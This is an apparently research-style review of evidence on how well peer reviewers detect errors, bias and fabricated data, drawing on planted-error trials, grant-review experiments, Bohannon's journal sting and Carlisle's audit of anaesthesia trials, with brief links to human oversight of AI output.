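Seeing authors' names can also change reviewers' recommendations without changing how many errors they find. In Godlee's trial, reviewers who did not know the authors' names found as many weaknesses as the others, but their odds of recommending rejection were about half as high. In a 2016 trial, Kanu Okike and colleagues gave 119 reviewers for an orthopaedic journal a mock manuscript with what The Scientist called five subtle mistakes. Some reviewers saw two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons named as authors, and the rest saw no names. HealthDay reported that 87% of those who saw the names recommended acceptance,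 compared with 68% of those who did not, and that the number of errors detected did not differ between the groups.

The names had opposite effects in the two trials, perhaps because Okike chose famous authors. In both trials, something other than the errors reviewers found changed their recommendations. An editor who sees only the recommendation cannot tell how much of it is based on faults in the paper.

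### When reviewers like the result

An experiment in *Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) suggests that reviewers look harder for errors when they dislike a paper's findings. Mahoney asked 75 referees of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which championed behaviourist psychology, to review a short paper, and 67 did. The paper dealt with whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop, as critics of behaviourism claimed and most behaviourists denied.

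The experiment in the paper was fictitious. Every referee read the same introduction and description of the methods, but the results differed. In one version, the rewarded children stayed more interested than the others, as behaviourists would hope. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels on two curves, so that the rewarded children appeared the least interested. A third version had no results. Two more groups of referees saw ambiguous results, interpreted in the discussion as favouring rewards for one group and as counting against them for the other.

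Referees rated identical methods at 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 6 when the results supported behaviourism and at 2.4 when they did not.

The manuscript also contained an unplanned mistake, a typing error that Mahoney missed before sending the paper out. The text said the researchers had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, and the tables showed data for 12. Mahoney later counted how many referees had pointed out the error. The counts below are calculated from his percentages and the sizes of the referee groups.

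| Version of the paper | Referees who noted the mistake | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results in favour of rewards | 3 of 12 | 25% |
| Results against rewards | 10 of 14 | 71.4% |
| No results | 5 of 14 | 35.7% |
| Ambiguous results, discussion in favour | 7 of 13 | 53.8% |
| Ambiguous results, discussion against | 4 of 14 | 28.6% |

The gap between the first two rows is large, but it depends on very few people. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a probability of about 0.047 that a gap at least this large would arise by chance. That is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it would have been above the threshold if one more referee in the first group had noticed the mistake.

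The misprint by itself is weak evidence. The last two rows run in the opposite direction, with more referees noting the mistake when the discussion agreed with them. Across the two favourable versions, 40% of referees noted it, compared with 50% across the two unfavourable ones, which is hardly a difference. In Mahoney's defence, the discussion did not seem to influence the referees' ratings either, so they may have reacted to the data alone. The group without results is also hard to compare with the others, because it saw only one of the two contradictions.

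A much larger trial supports Mahoney's conclusion. Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010), in *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*, had 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals read one of two versions of a randomised trial. The versions differed only in whether the treatment worked or made no difference. According to a summary by EASE, the European Association of Science Editors, reviewers detected more errors in the version where it made no difference. They were more likely to recommend publishing the positive version, and they scored its methods higher although the methods sections were the same.

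The two studies concern slightly different preferences. Mahoney's referees had a theory to defend, while Emerson's were probably just more interested in a treatment that works than in one that doesn't. The studies also don't show why reviewers told the editor less about the errors when they welcomed the result. They may have read the paper less carefully, or they may have noticed the same faults and thought them too small to mention in a paper they wanted published.

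The finding suggests a problem with training AI systems on human approval, because raters may report the fewest errors in the answers they like.

### What a clean review is worth

An editor, or a developer deciding whether to use an AI system's output, usually has to act on reviews without knowing where the errors are, so they need to know how much a favourable review should reassure them.

Suppose 20% of papers contain a serious flaw. A reviewer catches 30% of the flaws, about the rate in the trials, and wrongly objects to 10% of sound papers. Of 1,000 papers, 200 are flawed, and the reviewer passes 140 of them. The other 800 are sound, and the reviewer passes 720. So 860 papers get a clean review, and 140 of those are flawed:

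140 / (140 + 720) ≈ 16.3%

Before the review, the chance of a flaw was 20%. A clean review lowers it to about 16%.

An objection is much more informative. The reviewer objects to 60 flawed papers and 80 sound ones, so 43% of the papers objected to are flawed, more than twice the original share. Editors therefore have reason to spend time on reviewers' objections, even though most of the objections in this example are mistaken.

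With three reviewers who err independently, a flawed paper gets three clean reviews with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and a sound one with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. The chance of a flaw after three clean reviews is

(0.2 × 0.343) / (0.2 × 0.343 + 0.8 × 0.729) ≈ 10.5%

Three clean reviews roughly halve the risk, but about 27% of sound papers would draw at least one objection from three reviewers.

It is generous to assume that reviewers' judgments are independent. Schroter's reviewers found biased randomisation far more often than errors of context, which means that some errors escape nearly everyone. Suppose that half of flaws are invisible to reviewers, so papers with these flaws draw objections as often as sound papers do, 10% of the time. Papers with the other half draw objections 50% of the time. The average is still 30%, so a single reviewer looks as good as before.

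| Clean reviews | Chance of a flaw if reviewers err independently | Chance of a flaw if half of all flaws are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| 3 | 10.5% | 12.8% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 11.1% |

In the last column, no number of clean reviews can bring the risk below 11.1%, because the reviewers' errors are correlated. Enough reviews will catch nearly all the visible flaws, but reviewers still can't tell papers with invisible flaws from sound ones.

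The 10% false-alarm rate is an assumption. Godlee and Schroter counted how many planted errors reviewers found, but not how often they complained about sound parts of a paper. This gap is serious because if reviewers also objected to 30% of sound papers, their reviews would carry no information about flaws.

### What reviewers leave out of their reports

A reviewer's report may leave out errors that the reviewer noticed. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary health care at Oxford, was among those who received the BMJ's paper with eight errors. In a 2015 letter to *Times Higher Education*, Greenhalgh recalled telling the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable. The review listed three fatal flaws and offered a fuller list on request, but nobody asked for it. Greenhalgh suspected that many other reviewers also wrote a quick paragraph to get the paper rejected and returned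 to their day jobs.

She also objected that the BMJ treated review as a technical matter of spotting errors, when it is a matter of interpretation and judgement. Smith replied that some of the planted errors concerned interpretation.

Her first point is a good one, and Schroter and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to justify rejecting the paper. But stopping early cannot account for most of the missed errors, because the reviewers who recommended rejection were the ones with a reason to stop, yet they reported the most errors. Those who recommended acceptance had no such reason, and at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* they reported only 17% of the major errors. They may have noticed a few more that they thought too minor to mention, but it is hard to believe they knew of many major errors and recommended acceptance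 anyway.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Schroter's test papers were worse than those BMJ reviewers normally receive. Some reviewers searched the literature and discovered that the papers came from published articles. A few then assumed that the work must be good, while others realised that somebody had tampered with it and searched harder for errors.

It isn't clear whether real errors are easier or harder to find than planted ones. A planted error may stand out because the rest of the paper does not fit it. Authors also tend to remove their most obvious mistakes before submitting, so those that remain may be the kind that knowledgeable people overlook. Both effects would make the detection rates in these experiments higher than the rates for real errors. But real errors could also be easier to find, because an author with an error in the design often has to write around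 it, and an experienced reader may notice that the explanation is forced.

Studies of errors that nobody planted suggest that the experiments do not greatly underestimate how many errors reviewers catch. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. *Do reviewers and editors detect inadequate descriptions of treatments?* found that 57% of published papers described a treatment too poorly for others to repeat it. Reviewers and editors had missed most of these problems, but when they did notice one, authors fixed it about two-thirds of the time.

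These were mostly omissions, such as leaving out the materials that therapists had used. Missing information may be harder to notice than a wrong statement because nothing on the page draws attention to it, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.

### Low effort or low ability

A reviewer who misses an error may not know enough to recognise it, or may not have looked carefully. Longer reviews would help only with carelessness.

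The reviewers in these trials spent little time on each paper. In the BMJ trial, trained reviewers took an average of 117 minutes per paper and untrained reviewers took 108.5, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce and colleagues, 2016). In Martyn's imaginary conversation between Socrates and a journal editor, the editor says that a review takes at least a couple of hours and admits that hardly anyone receives training for the job. The BMJ did not pay Schroter's reviewers, who knew that the papers were part of a study and that no author was waiting for a decision.

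Effort seems to have mattered. Reviewers who dropped out of the trial after the first paper had found 2.11 major errors in it on average, compared with 2.67 for those who continued. Those less committed to the study probably read less carefully. But even the reviewers who continued found fewer than a third of the errors.

Two of the groups in Godlee's trial worked under the same conditions, except that only one knew it was taking part in a study. The trial found no significant differences between any of its groups. Low effort in an artificial setting is therefore unlikely to explain the result, because reviewers who believed they were doing an ordinary review for the BMJ did no better. However, they may also put little effort into ordinary reviews.

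Chance alone does not explain why some reviewers found many kinds of errors and others found hardly any. In Godlee's trial, if every reviewer had had a one-in-four chance of finding each weakness, about 10% would have found none, but 16% found none. On Schroter's first paper, the number of major errors found had a standard deviation of 1.9. It would have been no more than about 1.4 if all the reviewers had been equally likely to find any given error.

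Editors could partly tell which reviewers were better at finding flaws. *Reliability of Editors' Subjective Quality Ratings of Peer Reviews of Manuscripts* (Callaham, Baxt and colleagues, 1998) compared editors' ratings of reviewers with the reviewers' performance on a fictitious manuscript. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones. How often reviewers recommended acceptance was a poor predictor of how many flaws they found, so a harsh reviewer is not necessarily careful. The study could not determine whether good ratings reflected skill or diligence.

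Schroter and colleagues limited their test papers to trials of medical records and communication, topics that apply to all areas of health care, so that reviewers would not need specialist knowledge of a disease. Anyone who reviews clinical trials should recognise biased randomisation, yet most of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection failed to report it. Since they lacked little of the knowledge they needed, inattention must explain a good part of the failure. It may not explain all of it, because training temporarily helped reviewers find more errors without making them take longer, which suggests that some had not known what to look for.

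Mahoney's referees show that reviewers can work hard and still misdirect their effort. Several sent reading lists for the fictitious author, one wrote almost 2,000 words, and another worked out a statistical analysis of the invented data by hand. Yet only 29 of the 67 referees pointed out that eight children cannot form groups of three.

An experiment could separate effort from ability by varying them one at a time. Researchers could give some reviewers two hours and others two weeks, and pay them for each genuine error they find. They could also show reviewers the flawed passage and ask whether anything is wrong with it. Reviewers who recognise the error at once had the knowledge to find it but failed to search, while those who still see nothing wrong after two weeks probably lack the knowledge and would not be helped by more time.

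Even if low effort explains most of the missed errors, reviewers may struggle to find more time. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) estimate in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that they would need months to fully review what their AI agents produced within weeks.

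## Studies that compare specialists with non-specialists

More time would not help reviewers who lack the knowledge to recognise an error. Researchers have studied how much that knowledge matters by comparing reviewers who know a topic well with reviewers who know it less well, but they have measured different abilities. These include finding technical errors, predicting whether a finding will hold up or a project will succeed, and writing reviews that editors rate highly. A reviewer who has one of these abilities may lack another. A student may spot a faulty equation without knowing whether a second experiment would confirm the paper's main result, and an editor may admire a thorough, courteous review that misses the equation.

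### Close experts give lower scores

The cleanest comparison comes from *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), which reports an experiment run with administrators at a US medical school as part of a grant competition. The team invited short proposals, about six pages on average, for research on diseases of the hormone system, and received 150. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators, in three groups of roughly equal size. One group had published on these diseases, another had not but had co-written papers with someone who had, and the third had no link to the field. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without seeing the names of the applicants or the other evaluators.

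A librarian labeled each proposal with the standard subject headings used to index medical papers. To measure how close an evaluator was to a proposal, the researchers compared these headings with those on the evaluator's publications, then ranked all 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs from closest to most distant. Evaluators received proposals at random, so good proposals could not have gone mainly to one kind of evaluator.

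Evaluators who had never published on the diseases gave scores 0.37 points higher on average. On the finer measure, the most distant evaluators scored a proposal 0.86 points higher than the closest did, after adjusting for how lenient each evaluator was and how well each proposal scored overall. The standard error was 0.33, so the true difference could plausibly be between 0.2 and 1.5 points.

Boudreau and colleagues favor the explanation that experts notice flaws in a proposal that other evaluators miss, though anyone can see its attractions. They also considered two other explanations. If distant evaluators were simply less precise, their scores should have been more scattered around the same average, but the scatter did not change with distance. If close experts were holding back competitors, the researchers expected them to react especially strongly to the very closest proposals, or to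 close proposals that were also highly original, and they found neither pattern.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not test it directly because nobody knew the proposals' true quality. The close experts may have seen real faults, or they may have been too severe. Distant evaluators may also have hesitated to mark down work they did not fully understand. The researchers also ranked the proposals using only the closest experts' scores. On average, a proposal's position in this ranking differed by 32 places from its position in the ranking by all evaluators. Two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50. Some of the 32 must be noise, since an average of a few scores is less stable than an average of 14. When the researchers removed part of that noise, the experts' ranking of the best proposals moved further from everyone else's. So the experts probably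 saw something different in the best proposals, though this does not show that they were right.

The published figures imply that distance explains at most about 2% of the variation in the scores that one proposal received, although Boudreau calls the share substantial in his 2026 review. Distance runs evenly from 0 to 1, so its standard deviation is 0.29. Multiplying that by the 0.86-point difference across the full range gives about 0.25 points. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 after the same adjustments for leniency and standing, and (0.25 / 1.7)² ≈ 0.02. A difference of nearly a point could still decide a tight competition if several close experts happened to evaluate one proposal and none evaluated its rival.

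Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators marked down highly novel proposals by similar amounts whether their own expertise was close to the proposal's topic or far from it. They measured novelty by the share of a proposal's pairs of subject headings that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel fifth of proposals received markedly lower scores. The researchers suspect that evaluators misread ideas that do not fit what they already know. But they could not assign novelty at random, and they concede that very novel proposals may really have worse prospects.

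All the evaluators were accomplished medical researchers, so the experiment compared people from neighbouring specialities. They had 101 publications each on average, roughly ten times as many as the people whose proposals they read, and most had more research experience than the author. Scalable oversight has to deal with cases where the evaluator knows less than the author.

### Better information and more bias at the NIH

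Researchers can more easily study whether close experts are right when reviewers' decisions can be compared with later results. Li (2017) made this comparison for NIH grant review committees in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*. She counted a committee member as close to an applicant if the member had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. The working paper (Li, 2013) drew on almost 100,000 applications.

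Li started from a simple model of a reviewer advising a committee. Let *Q* be an application's quality and *U* the value of spending the money on something else. A reviewer with no connection to the work recommends it when its expected quality, given what the reviewer can tell from reading it, is above *U*. A reviewer in the same area can tell more from reading it, but also gains something personally, *B*, when the area receives money. That reviewer recommends the application when

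E(*Q* | what the reviewer can tell) > *U* − *B*

Bias lowers the standard for every application in the reviewer's area, whatever its quality. Better information helps good applications and hurts weak ones, so researchers can separate the two effects if they have a measure of quality. The model also implies that the committee does best to ignore the reviewer if the bias, *B*, is large enough.

Li needed to measure the quality of rejected applications as well as funded ones. NIH applicants often propose research that they have nearly finished, and they tend to publish it whether or not they get the grant. She therefore matched the titles of applications to papers that the same applicants published soon afterwards, too early for the grant to have affected them, and counted those papers' citations. She then compared applicants whose applications were reviewed at the same meeting and whose work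 had been cited by the same number of committee members, but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones.

In the 2013 version, each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation in quality. Part of this effect was bias, but the committees were also better at recognising good applications from people whose work a permanent member knew. Li's measure of this ability was more than 50% higher for those applicants. Li estimates that the quality of NIH-funded research would have fallen by 2 to 3% if the committees had treated them like everyone else. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the figure in the published article at around 3%.

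This is the best evidence that subject knowledge helps reviewers predict which research will succeed. Bias cancels much of the benefit, so the net gain is small, and the published article claims only that the benefits "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. Citations are also an imperfect test because many come from scientists in the same area. A reviewer who shares that area's tastes may predict citations well without being any better at recognising sound work.

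Reviewers close to the work they judged were more generous at the NIH and harsher at the medical school. Boudreau and colleagues point out that NIH reviewers knew the applicants' names and discussed the applications together, whereas their own evaluators worked alone and didn't know the applicants' names. Li also defined closeness by whom a reviewer cites, not by topic alone. Experts may be harsh on work in their own field but kinder when they know it comes from someone they respect, though neither study could test this.

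A related study suggests that expert panels as a whole can partly predict success, even among good proposals. Li and Agha followed more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. After they adjusted for the investigator's record and institution, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents. But every panel consisted of experts, so the study doesn't show whether non-specialists would have done as well.

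### Training, rank and editors' ratings

Journals more often judge reviewers by the quality of their reports. Editors at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, whose reviewers had received Baxt's fictitious manuscript, rate every review from 1 to 5. In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) asked 306 of the journal's reviewers about their careers and compared the answers with the ratings of 2,856 reviews.

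Academic rank, a course in critical appraisal, and having led a funded project did not predict better reviews. Reviewers who worked in university-run hospitals did somewhat better. So did those who had reviewed grant applications or sat on an editorial board, but each of these two advantages appeared in only one of two comparisons. Members of ethics boards did worse, for no obvious reason. Together, these characteristics were nearly useless for choosing reviewers. Given one acceptable review and one unacceptable one, a model using all these characteristics would have picked the acceptable one 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

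In the four earlier studies that Callaham and Tercier found on the same question, youth was the characteristic most often associated with better reviews. At the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, senior reviewers with a reputation as leaders in their field had the smallest share of good reviews and refused to review most often. At the BMJ, reviewers under 40 and those with training in epidemiology or statistics did better, but age and training explained only 2% of the variation in quality, and the time reviewers said they had spent explained none of it. A study of 201 internal medicine reviewers found a much stronger relationship. Reviewers who were under 40, worked at a leading institution, were known to the editor and did not know the authors' names had an 87% chance of writing a good review, compared with 7% for those with none of these characteristics. Only 4% of the reviewers had all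 four.

Experience did not help either. Callaham later analysed reviews written for the emergency medicine journal between 1994 and 2008, and Science News reported his conclusion that reviewers got worse over time. They differed mainly in how fast they declined. Callaham and Tercier suggest that younger reviewers may be more motivated and have fewer competing duties.

These results do not show that knowledge is unimportant. The reviewers differed in their credentials, but nearly all of them knew something about the subject, because the journal's editors chose them partly for how well their expertise matched the paper. The journal also stopped using reviewers who regularly received a 1 or a 2, and only 7% of the reviews in the study had such low ratings. As with the accepted papers at NeurIPS, it is hard to find what predicts quality in a group that no longer includes the worst cases.

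The ratings partly reflect accuracy, since this journal's highly rated reviewers had also found more of the flaws in the fictitious manuscript. But they are least informative about errors that only a specialist would catch, because an editor who does not understand a method cannot tell that a review has missed a flaw in it.

### Selected and mentored novices

*A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that seems to show beginners outperforming experienced reviewers. The researchers recruited students and recent graduates, nearly all from five leading US universities. Few of these recruits had the publications and reviewing experience the conference required of volunteers. Senior members of the programme committee later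 rated reviews from 1 (below expectations) to 3 (above expectations) without knowing which reviewers were novices.

| Reviewers | Reviews rated | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Novices in the experiment | 111 | 2.26 |
| Reviewers the conference had invited | 8,035 | 2.11 |
| Volunteers with some publications and reviewing experience | 3,589 | 2.02 |
| All regular reviewers | 11,624 | 2.08 |

The novices' reviews were also about two-thirds longer. After authors replied, novices revised their reviews in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for regular reviewers.

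The novices in the table were not typical beginners, however, because they had passed a selection test that regular reviewers did not have to take. The organisers gave 187 applicants one unpublished paper each to review, and 134 finished. The papers' authors and the research team judged these trial reviews, and the organisers invited the 52 people who had written the best ones.

Selection of this kind could account for the whole difference. Suppose the 134 applicants were on average as good as the regular reviewers, and the quality of their trial reviews followed a bell curve. The best 52 would then average about one standard deviation above the mean on the trial. The confidence intervals in the paper imply that ratings at the conference had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the novices' lead of 0.18 was about a third of a standard deviation. Selection alone would produce that lead if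 the quality of one review by a person correlates at about 0.35 with the quality of the next.

The novices got further help from a senior researcher, who answered their questions, and from the organisers, who sent them examples and extra reminders. Many of their first reviews at the conference discussed the authors instead of the paper, and the organisers asked them to correct this. Each novice had three papers, while regular reviewers had an average of 5.4, and the novices' papers were closer to their interests. New reviewers may also try harder. At NeurIPS in the same year, first-time reviewers' reviews were rated slightly higher than veterans', even though the first-time reviewers had not been specially selected or mentored.

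The comparison is also weak evidence about non-specialists, because the novices were new to reviewing but studied machine learning and read papers that suited them. They rated their own expertise at 2.83 out of 4, only slightly below the regular reviewers' 2.98, and were just as confident in their reviews. The organisers also did not define "quality" for the raters. Stelmakh and colleagues warn that raters may have used a review's length as a shortcut, which would have favoured the novices.

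The experiment's findings are useful to conferences that are short of reviewers. A single trial review and modest supervision (about half of one senior member's workload) produced reviewers whom the committee rated at least as highly as its usual ones. Stelmakh and colleagues do not think novices can replace experienced reviewers. They suggest that junior reviewers could check technical details such as proofs while senior ones judge a paper's importance, but they did not test either skill.

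### Predicting which findings replicate

All of these studies either measured the quality of judgements against other scientists' opinions, expressed through citations or ratings, or did not measure it at all. Attempts to repeat published experiments come closer to testing judgements against a known truth. A replication can fail because of a mistake in the second experiment, but its result does not depend on whether reviewers liked the first.

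In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020), Suzanne Hoogeveen, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to judge which of 27 prominent findings other researchers had managed to replicate. Those who read only a short description of each study were right 59% of the time. Those who also learned how strong the original statistical evidence was were right 67% of the time.

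Common sense about human behaviour gave laypeople an advantage over a coin toss, and one piece of technical information nearly doubled it. The researchers had worked out the strength of the evidence for them and described it in plain words. This is an encouraging sign that people can be helped to judge work beyond their expertise, but the helper must be honest and competent, because a layperson given a false summary would have had no way to notice.

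Experts appear to do slightly better than laypeople. *Predicting replicability* (2021), by Michael Gordon and colleagues, combined four projects in which researchers traded bets on whether findings would replicate. The market prices predicted the outcome correctly for 73% of 103 findings. This is not a fair comparison with laypeople, because the findings were different and a market pools the knowledge of many traders. *Estimating the Deep Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Yang Yang, Wu Youyou and Brian Uzzi, reported similar accuracies of 65 to 78% for an early machine learning model, which was trained on the text of papers with known replication results and tested on other papers. That model is far less capable than current AI systems.

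The narrow gap between laypeople and experts may be specific to claims about how people behave, which most people can understand and compare with some experience of their own. Laypeople have no comparable experience to help them judge a claim about a new optimisation algorithm or a protein. Predicting whether a study will replicate also requires only a yes or no, which a person can get right without knowing what is wrong with the study. A developer correcting an AI system's work needs to know where the fault is.

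### The missing test of error detection

None of these comparisons measured how many errors specialists and non-specialists find in the same paper. Researchers could test this by planting errors, but Schroter's test papers required no specialist knowledge. Callaham and Tercier note that reviewers at their emergency medicine journal detected planted flaws about as well as reviewers at a large general medical journal and a small Scandinavian one. The journals used different papers, so the similarity is weak evidence about the effect of expertise.

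The indirect evidence suggests that the right kind of knowledge helps. Close experts at the medical school may have given lower scores because they noticed more faults, but the researchers asked only for a score, not a list of problems. Adding a statistician to the reviewers modestly improved papers at a Spanish medical journal, but those papers also received an extra review.

How much expertise helps probably depends on the error. A specialist in hormones has no particular advantage in recognising biased randomisation. But if a trial relies on a new blood test that gives false readings in patients taking a certain drug, the hormone specialist may be the only reviewer who knows it. Experimenters have mostly planted errors of the first kind, because they need errors that they can be sure about and that many reviewers could reasonably catch. The detection rates they report may therefore overstate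 how well reviewers check work whose important errors take specialist knowledge to spot.

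## Fake papers and undetected fraud

In the planted-error trials, any reviewer who knew what to look for could find the faults in the paper itself. Honest mistakes are often visible in this way because the author is not trying to hide anything. If doctors chose which patients got the new drug, for example, the authors may well report it in the methods section. But authors who invent their data can describe sound methods and draw conclusions that follow from the results, even though nobody ran the trial.

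A reviewer who has only the manuscript can do little to detect fake data. Carlisle (2020) explains in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* that the averages and percentages in a paper give few clues about whether the data are real. The exception is the table describing patients at the start of a randomised trial. Chance alone should decide how much the groups differ in age or weight, so a statistician can work out whether they are suspiciously alike or unlike. The results can't be checked this way because nobody knows in advance how well the treatment works. A typical paper reports about five of these starting measurements, whereas the median spreadsheet that Carlisle obtained from authors had 4,559 cells.

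### A flawed paper sent to 304 journals

The journalist John Bohannon tested whether some journals check papers at all. For Science's *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013), he invented a study of a cancer drug extracted from lichen and submitted versions of it, under made-up names, to 304 open-access journals. These journals are free to read and charge authors for publication, so they earn money by accepting papers. Bohannon drew them from a list of reputable open-access journals and a list of publishers that a librarian, Jeffrey Beall, considered "predatory". He chose one suitable English-language journal from each publisher that charged such fees.

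The paper's faults were serious and easy to see. According to a caption, the drug worked better at higher doses, but the graph showed the same effect at every dose. Only the treated cells had also received alcohol, which kills cells. A second experiment was supposed to show that the drug made cells more sensitive to radiation, but the comparison cells received no radiation. Two groups of molecular biologists at Harvard read drafts to make sure a competent reviewer would notice the flaws.

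By the time the article went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. Another 20 were still considering it, and 29 seemed to be defunct. Only 106 journals showed any sign of having reviewed the paper, and 70% of those accepted it. Reviewers mentioned a scientific problem in 36 cases, and editors accepted 16 of those papers anyway. The table below gives the remaining counts, calculated from these figures by assuming that all 36 critical reviews came from journals that reached a decision.

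| What the journal did | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of review | about 83 | about 66 |
| Review that named no scientific problem | about 58 | about 12 |
| Review that named a scientific problem | 16 | 20 |

Most of the reviews dealt only with layout, formatting and language. About two-thirds of the journals that reviewed the paper named none of its scientific faults, whereas only 16% of the *British Medical Journal*'s reviewers found none of Godlee's eight weaknesses. Bohannon designed the faults so that anyone with more than a school knowledge of chemistry should spot them, so lack of expertise cannot explain the difference. Many of these journals probably had little interest in finding faults.

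Bohannon's experiment provides less evidence about fraud than its fame suggests. A reviewer who objected to the missing controls had found a flaw in the reported experiment, but had not discovered that it never took place. In The Scholarly Kitchen's interview *Post Open Access Sting* (2013), Bohannon mentioned one publisher, based in Thailand, that had accepted the paper. The publisher said it had known the authors and data were fake, and claimed to have accepted the paper as a counter-sting.

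### The missing comparison

Critics objected that Bohannon had tested no subscription journals, a point the neurobiologist Björn Brembs made the day after publication. David Roos, the biologist whose complaint about a publisher prompted the investigation, strongly suspected that subscription journals would have produced the same result.

Bohannon replied that he wanted to know how many fee-charging open-access publishers provide the review they promise, and that this didn't require a control group of other journals. He is right about that question, and he had approached every eligible publisher. But his figures cannot show that charging authors causes poor review, although many readers drew that conclusion.

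Comparisons within the study are more informative. Among publishers that reached a decision, 82% of those on Beall's list accepted the paper, compared with 45% of those in the directory of reputable journals. Journals from the well-known publishers Elsevier, Sage and Wolters Kluwer also accepted it. *PLOS ONE*, which critics had accused of lax standards, checked the paper more thoroughly than most and rejected it.

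Bohannon considered it more legitimate to criticize him for counting every journal equally, including journals that publish very little. The share of open-access articles that get such poor scrutiny could therefore be much lower than 60%, but nobody had calculated it when he gave the interview.

A corrected version of the paper would have been a more useful control than a group of subscription journals. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how many of the 98 rejections were related to the paper's faults. About two-thirds of the rejections came from journals that showed no sign of review. Some editors at those journals may have noticed the faults themselves, and others may have found the topic unsuitable.

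### Raw data at an anaesthesia journal

Carlisle, a consultant anaesthetist and an editor of *Anaesthesia*, had already uncovered false data in published trials. He examined all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them he also had individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement.

He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials with spreadsheets (44%) and in 6 of the 373 without (2%). He called a trial a "zombie" if its false data were bad enough that he thought a journal would have to retract it. By that standard, 26% of the trials with spreadsheets and 1% of those without were zombies.

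Carlisle counted impossible values and wrong calculations as "false" data, along with copied blocks of patient records. He did not need to decide whether anyone had lied, so "false" does not always mean fraudulent here. The journal published two of the trials after working with the authors to correct what the editors believed were minor, unintentional errors.

The gap between 44% and 2% could partly reflect which trials Carlisle looked at more closely. *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us* (Ioannidis, 2020), an editorial published with the study, called the 153 trials a "biased, select sample". Until March 2019, Carlisle mostly requested spreadsheets for trials that already looked suspicious. After that, the journal routinely requested them for trials from seven countries, including the five that submitted the most trials.

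Suspicion about particular trials explains very little of the gap. Only 16 of the 153 spreadsheets date from the first period, and 8 of those contained false data. Without those 16, the share of trials with false data among those with spreadsheets is still 43%.

Differences between countries could matter more, but the change in policy provides a way to check this. The table below uses Carlisle's counts for every trial submitted, whether or not he saw its data, so it does not depend on which trials he chose to investigate.

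| Trials submitted from | False data found before March 2019 | False data found after March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 4% of 314 | 29% of 212 |
| China | 9% of 47 | 47% of 49 |
| South Korea | 3% of 61 | 19% of 26 |
| India | 4% of 27 | 41% of 17 |
| Japan | 0% of 19 | 13% of 16 |
| Egypt | 20% of 25 | 100% of 7 |

The share rose steeply in all five countries, though some of the numbers are very small, and these countries made up about the same proportion of submissions in both periods. Unless authors suddenly became much less honest or careful in spring 2019, most of the increase came from looking at the data. If 29% of the earlier trials also had false data, that would be about 90 trials, of which Carlisle found 12, or 13%. Spreadsheets exposed 8 of those 12, so he could detect even less from manuscripts alone.

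Selection by country does seem to have affected how serious the problems were. In the second period, 108 trials with spreadsheets came from the seven countries. Carlisle found false data in 44% of these and judged 31% to be zombies. Among the 29 trials with spreadsheets from other countries, he found false data in 41% but judged only one trial to be a zombie. Most of the 29 were probably trials that the journal had provisionally accepted, since it asked for data on all of those too, so they may have been better than average.

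Carlisle's judgement may also explain part of the difference. He writes that he was more willing to condemn a trial if its authors had submitted a zombie before, and he wonders whether his expectations magnified a bias against submissions from China and Egypt. No one else classified the trials independently.

### Access and expertise

Carlisle's study comes close to separating the access gap from the knowledge gap, because one person made all the judgements. Few people knew more than he did about detecting false trial data, yet he found almost none when he had only the manuscript. His statistical test of patients' starting measurements didn't help much either, since 61 of the 73 trials with false data had unremarkable results on it. A more expert reviewer would have had the same trouble, but even a less expert one might have noticed at least the crudest copying if given the spreadsheets.

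Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, looked for other signs that could have identified the bad trials. They examined 209 of the trials submitted after the policy changed, including 35 that the journal had judged bad enough to deserve retraction, all of which had patient data available. The bad trials were about as likely as the others to have been publicly registered before they began (94% against 93%), and were similar in size. They had somewhat fewer authors, and all took place at a single centre, as did nearly all the rest. A standard checklist for bias in trials did not pick them out either, rating 34% of them "high risk" compared with 44% of a group with milder problems.

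This is good evidence that reading the paper carefully would not have been enough. However, Bramley and colleagues relied on the journal's original classifications, so any fabricated trials without spreadsheets would have counted as sound. That misclassification would make the two groups look more alike than they were.

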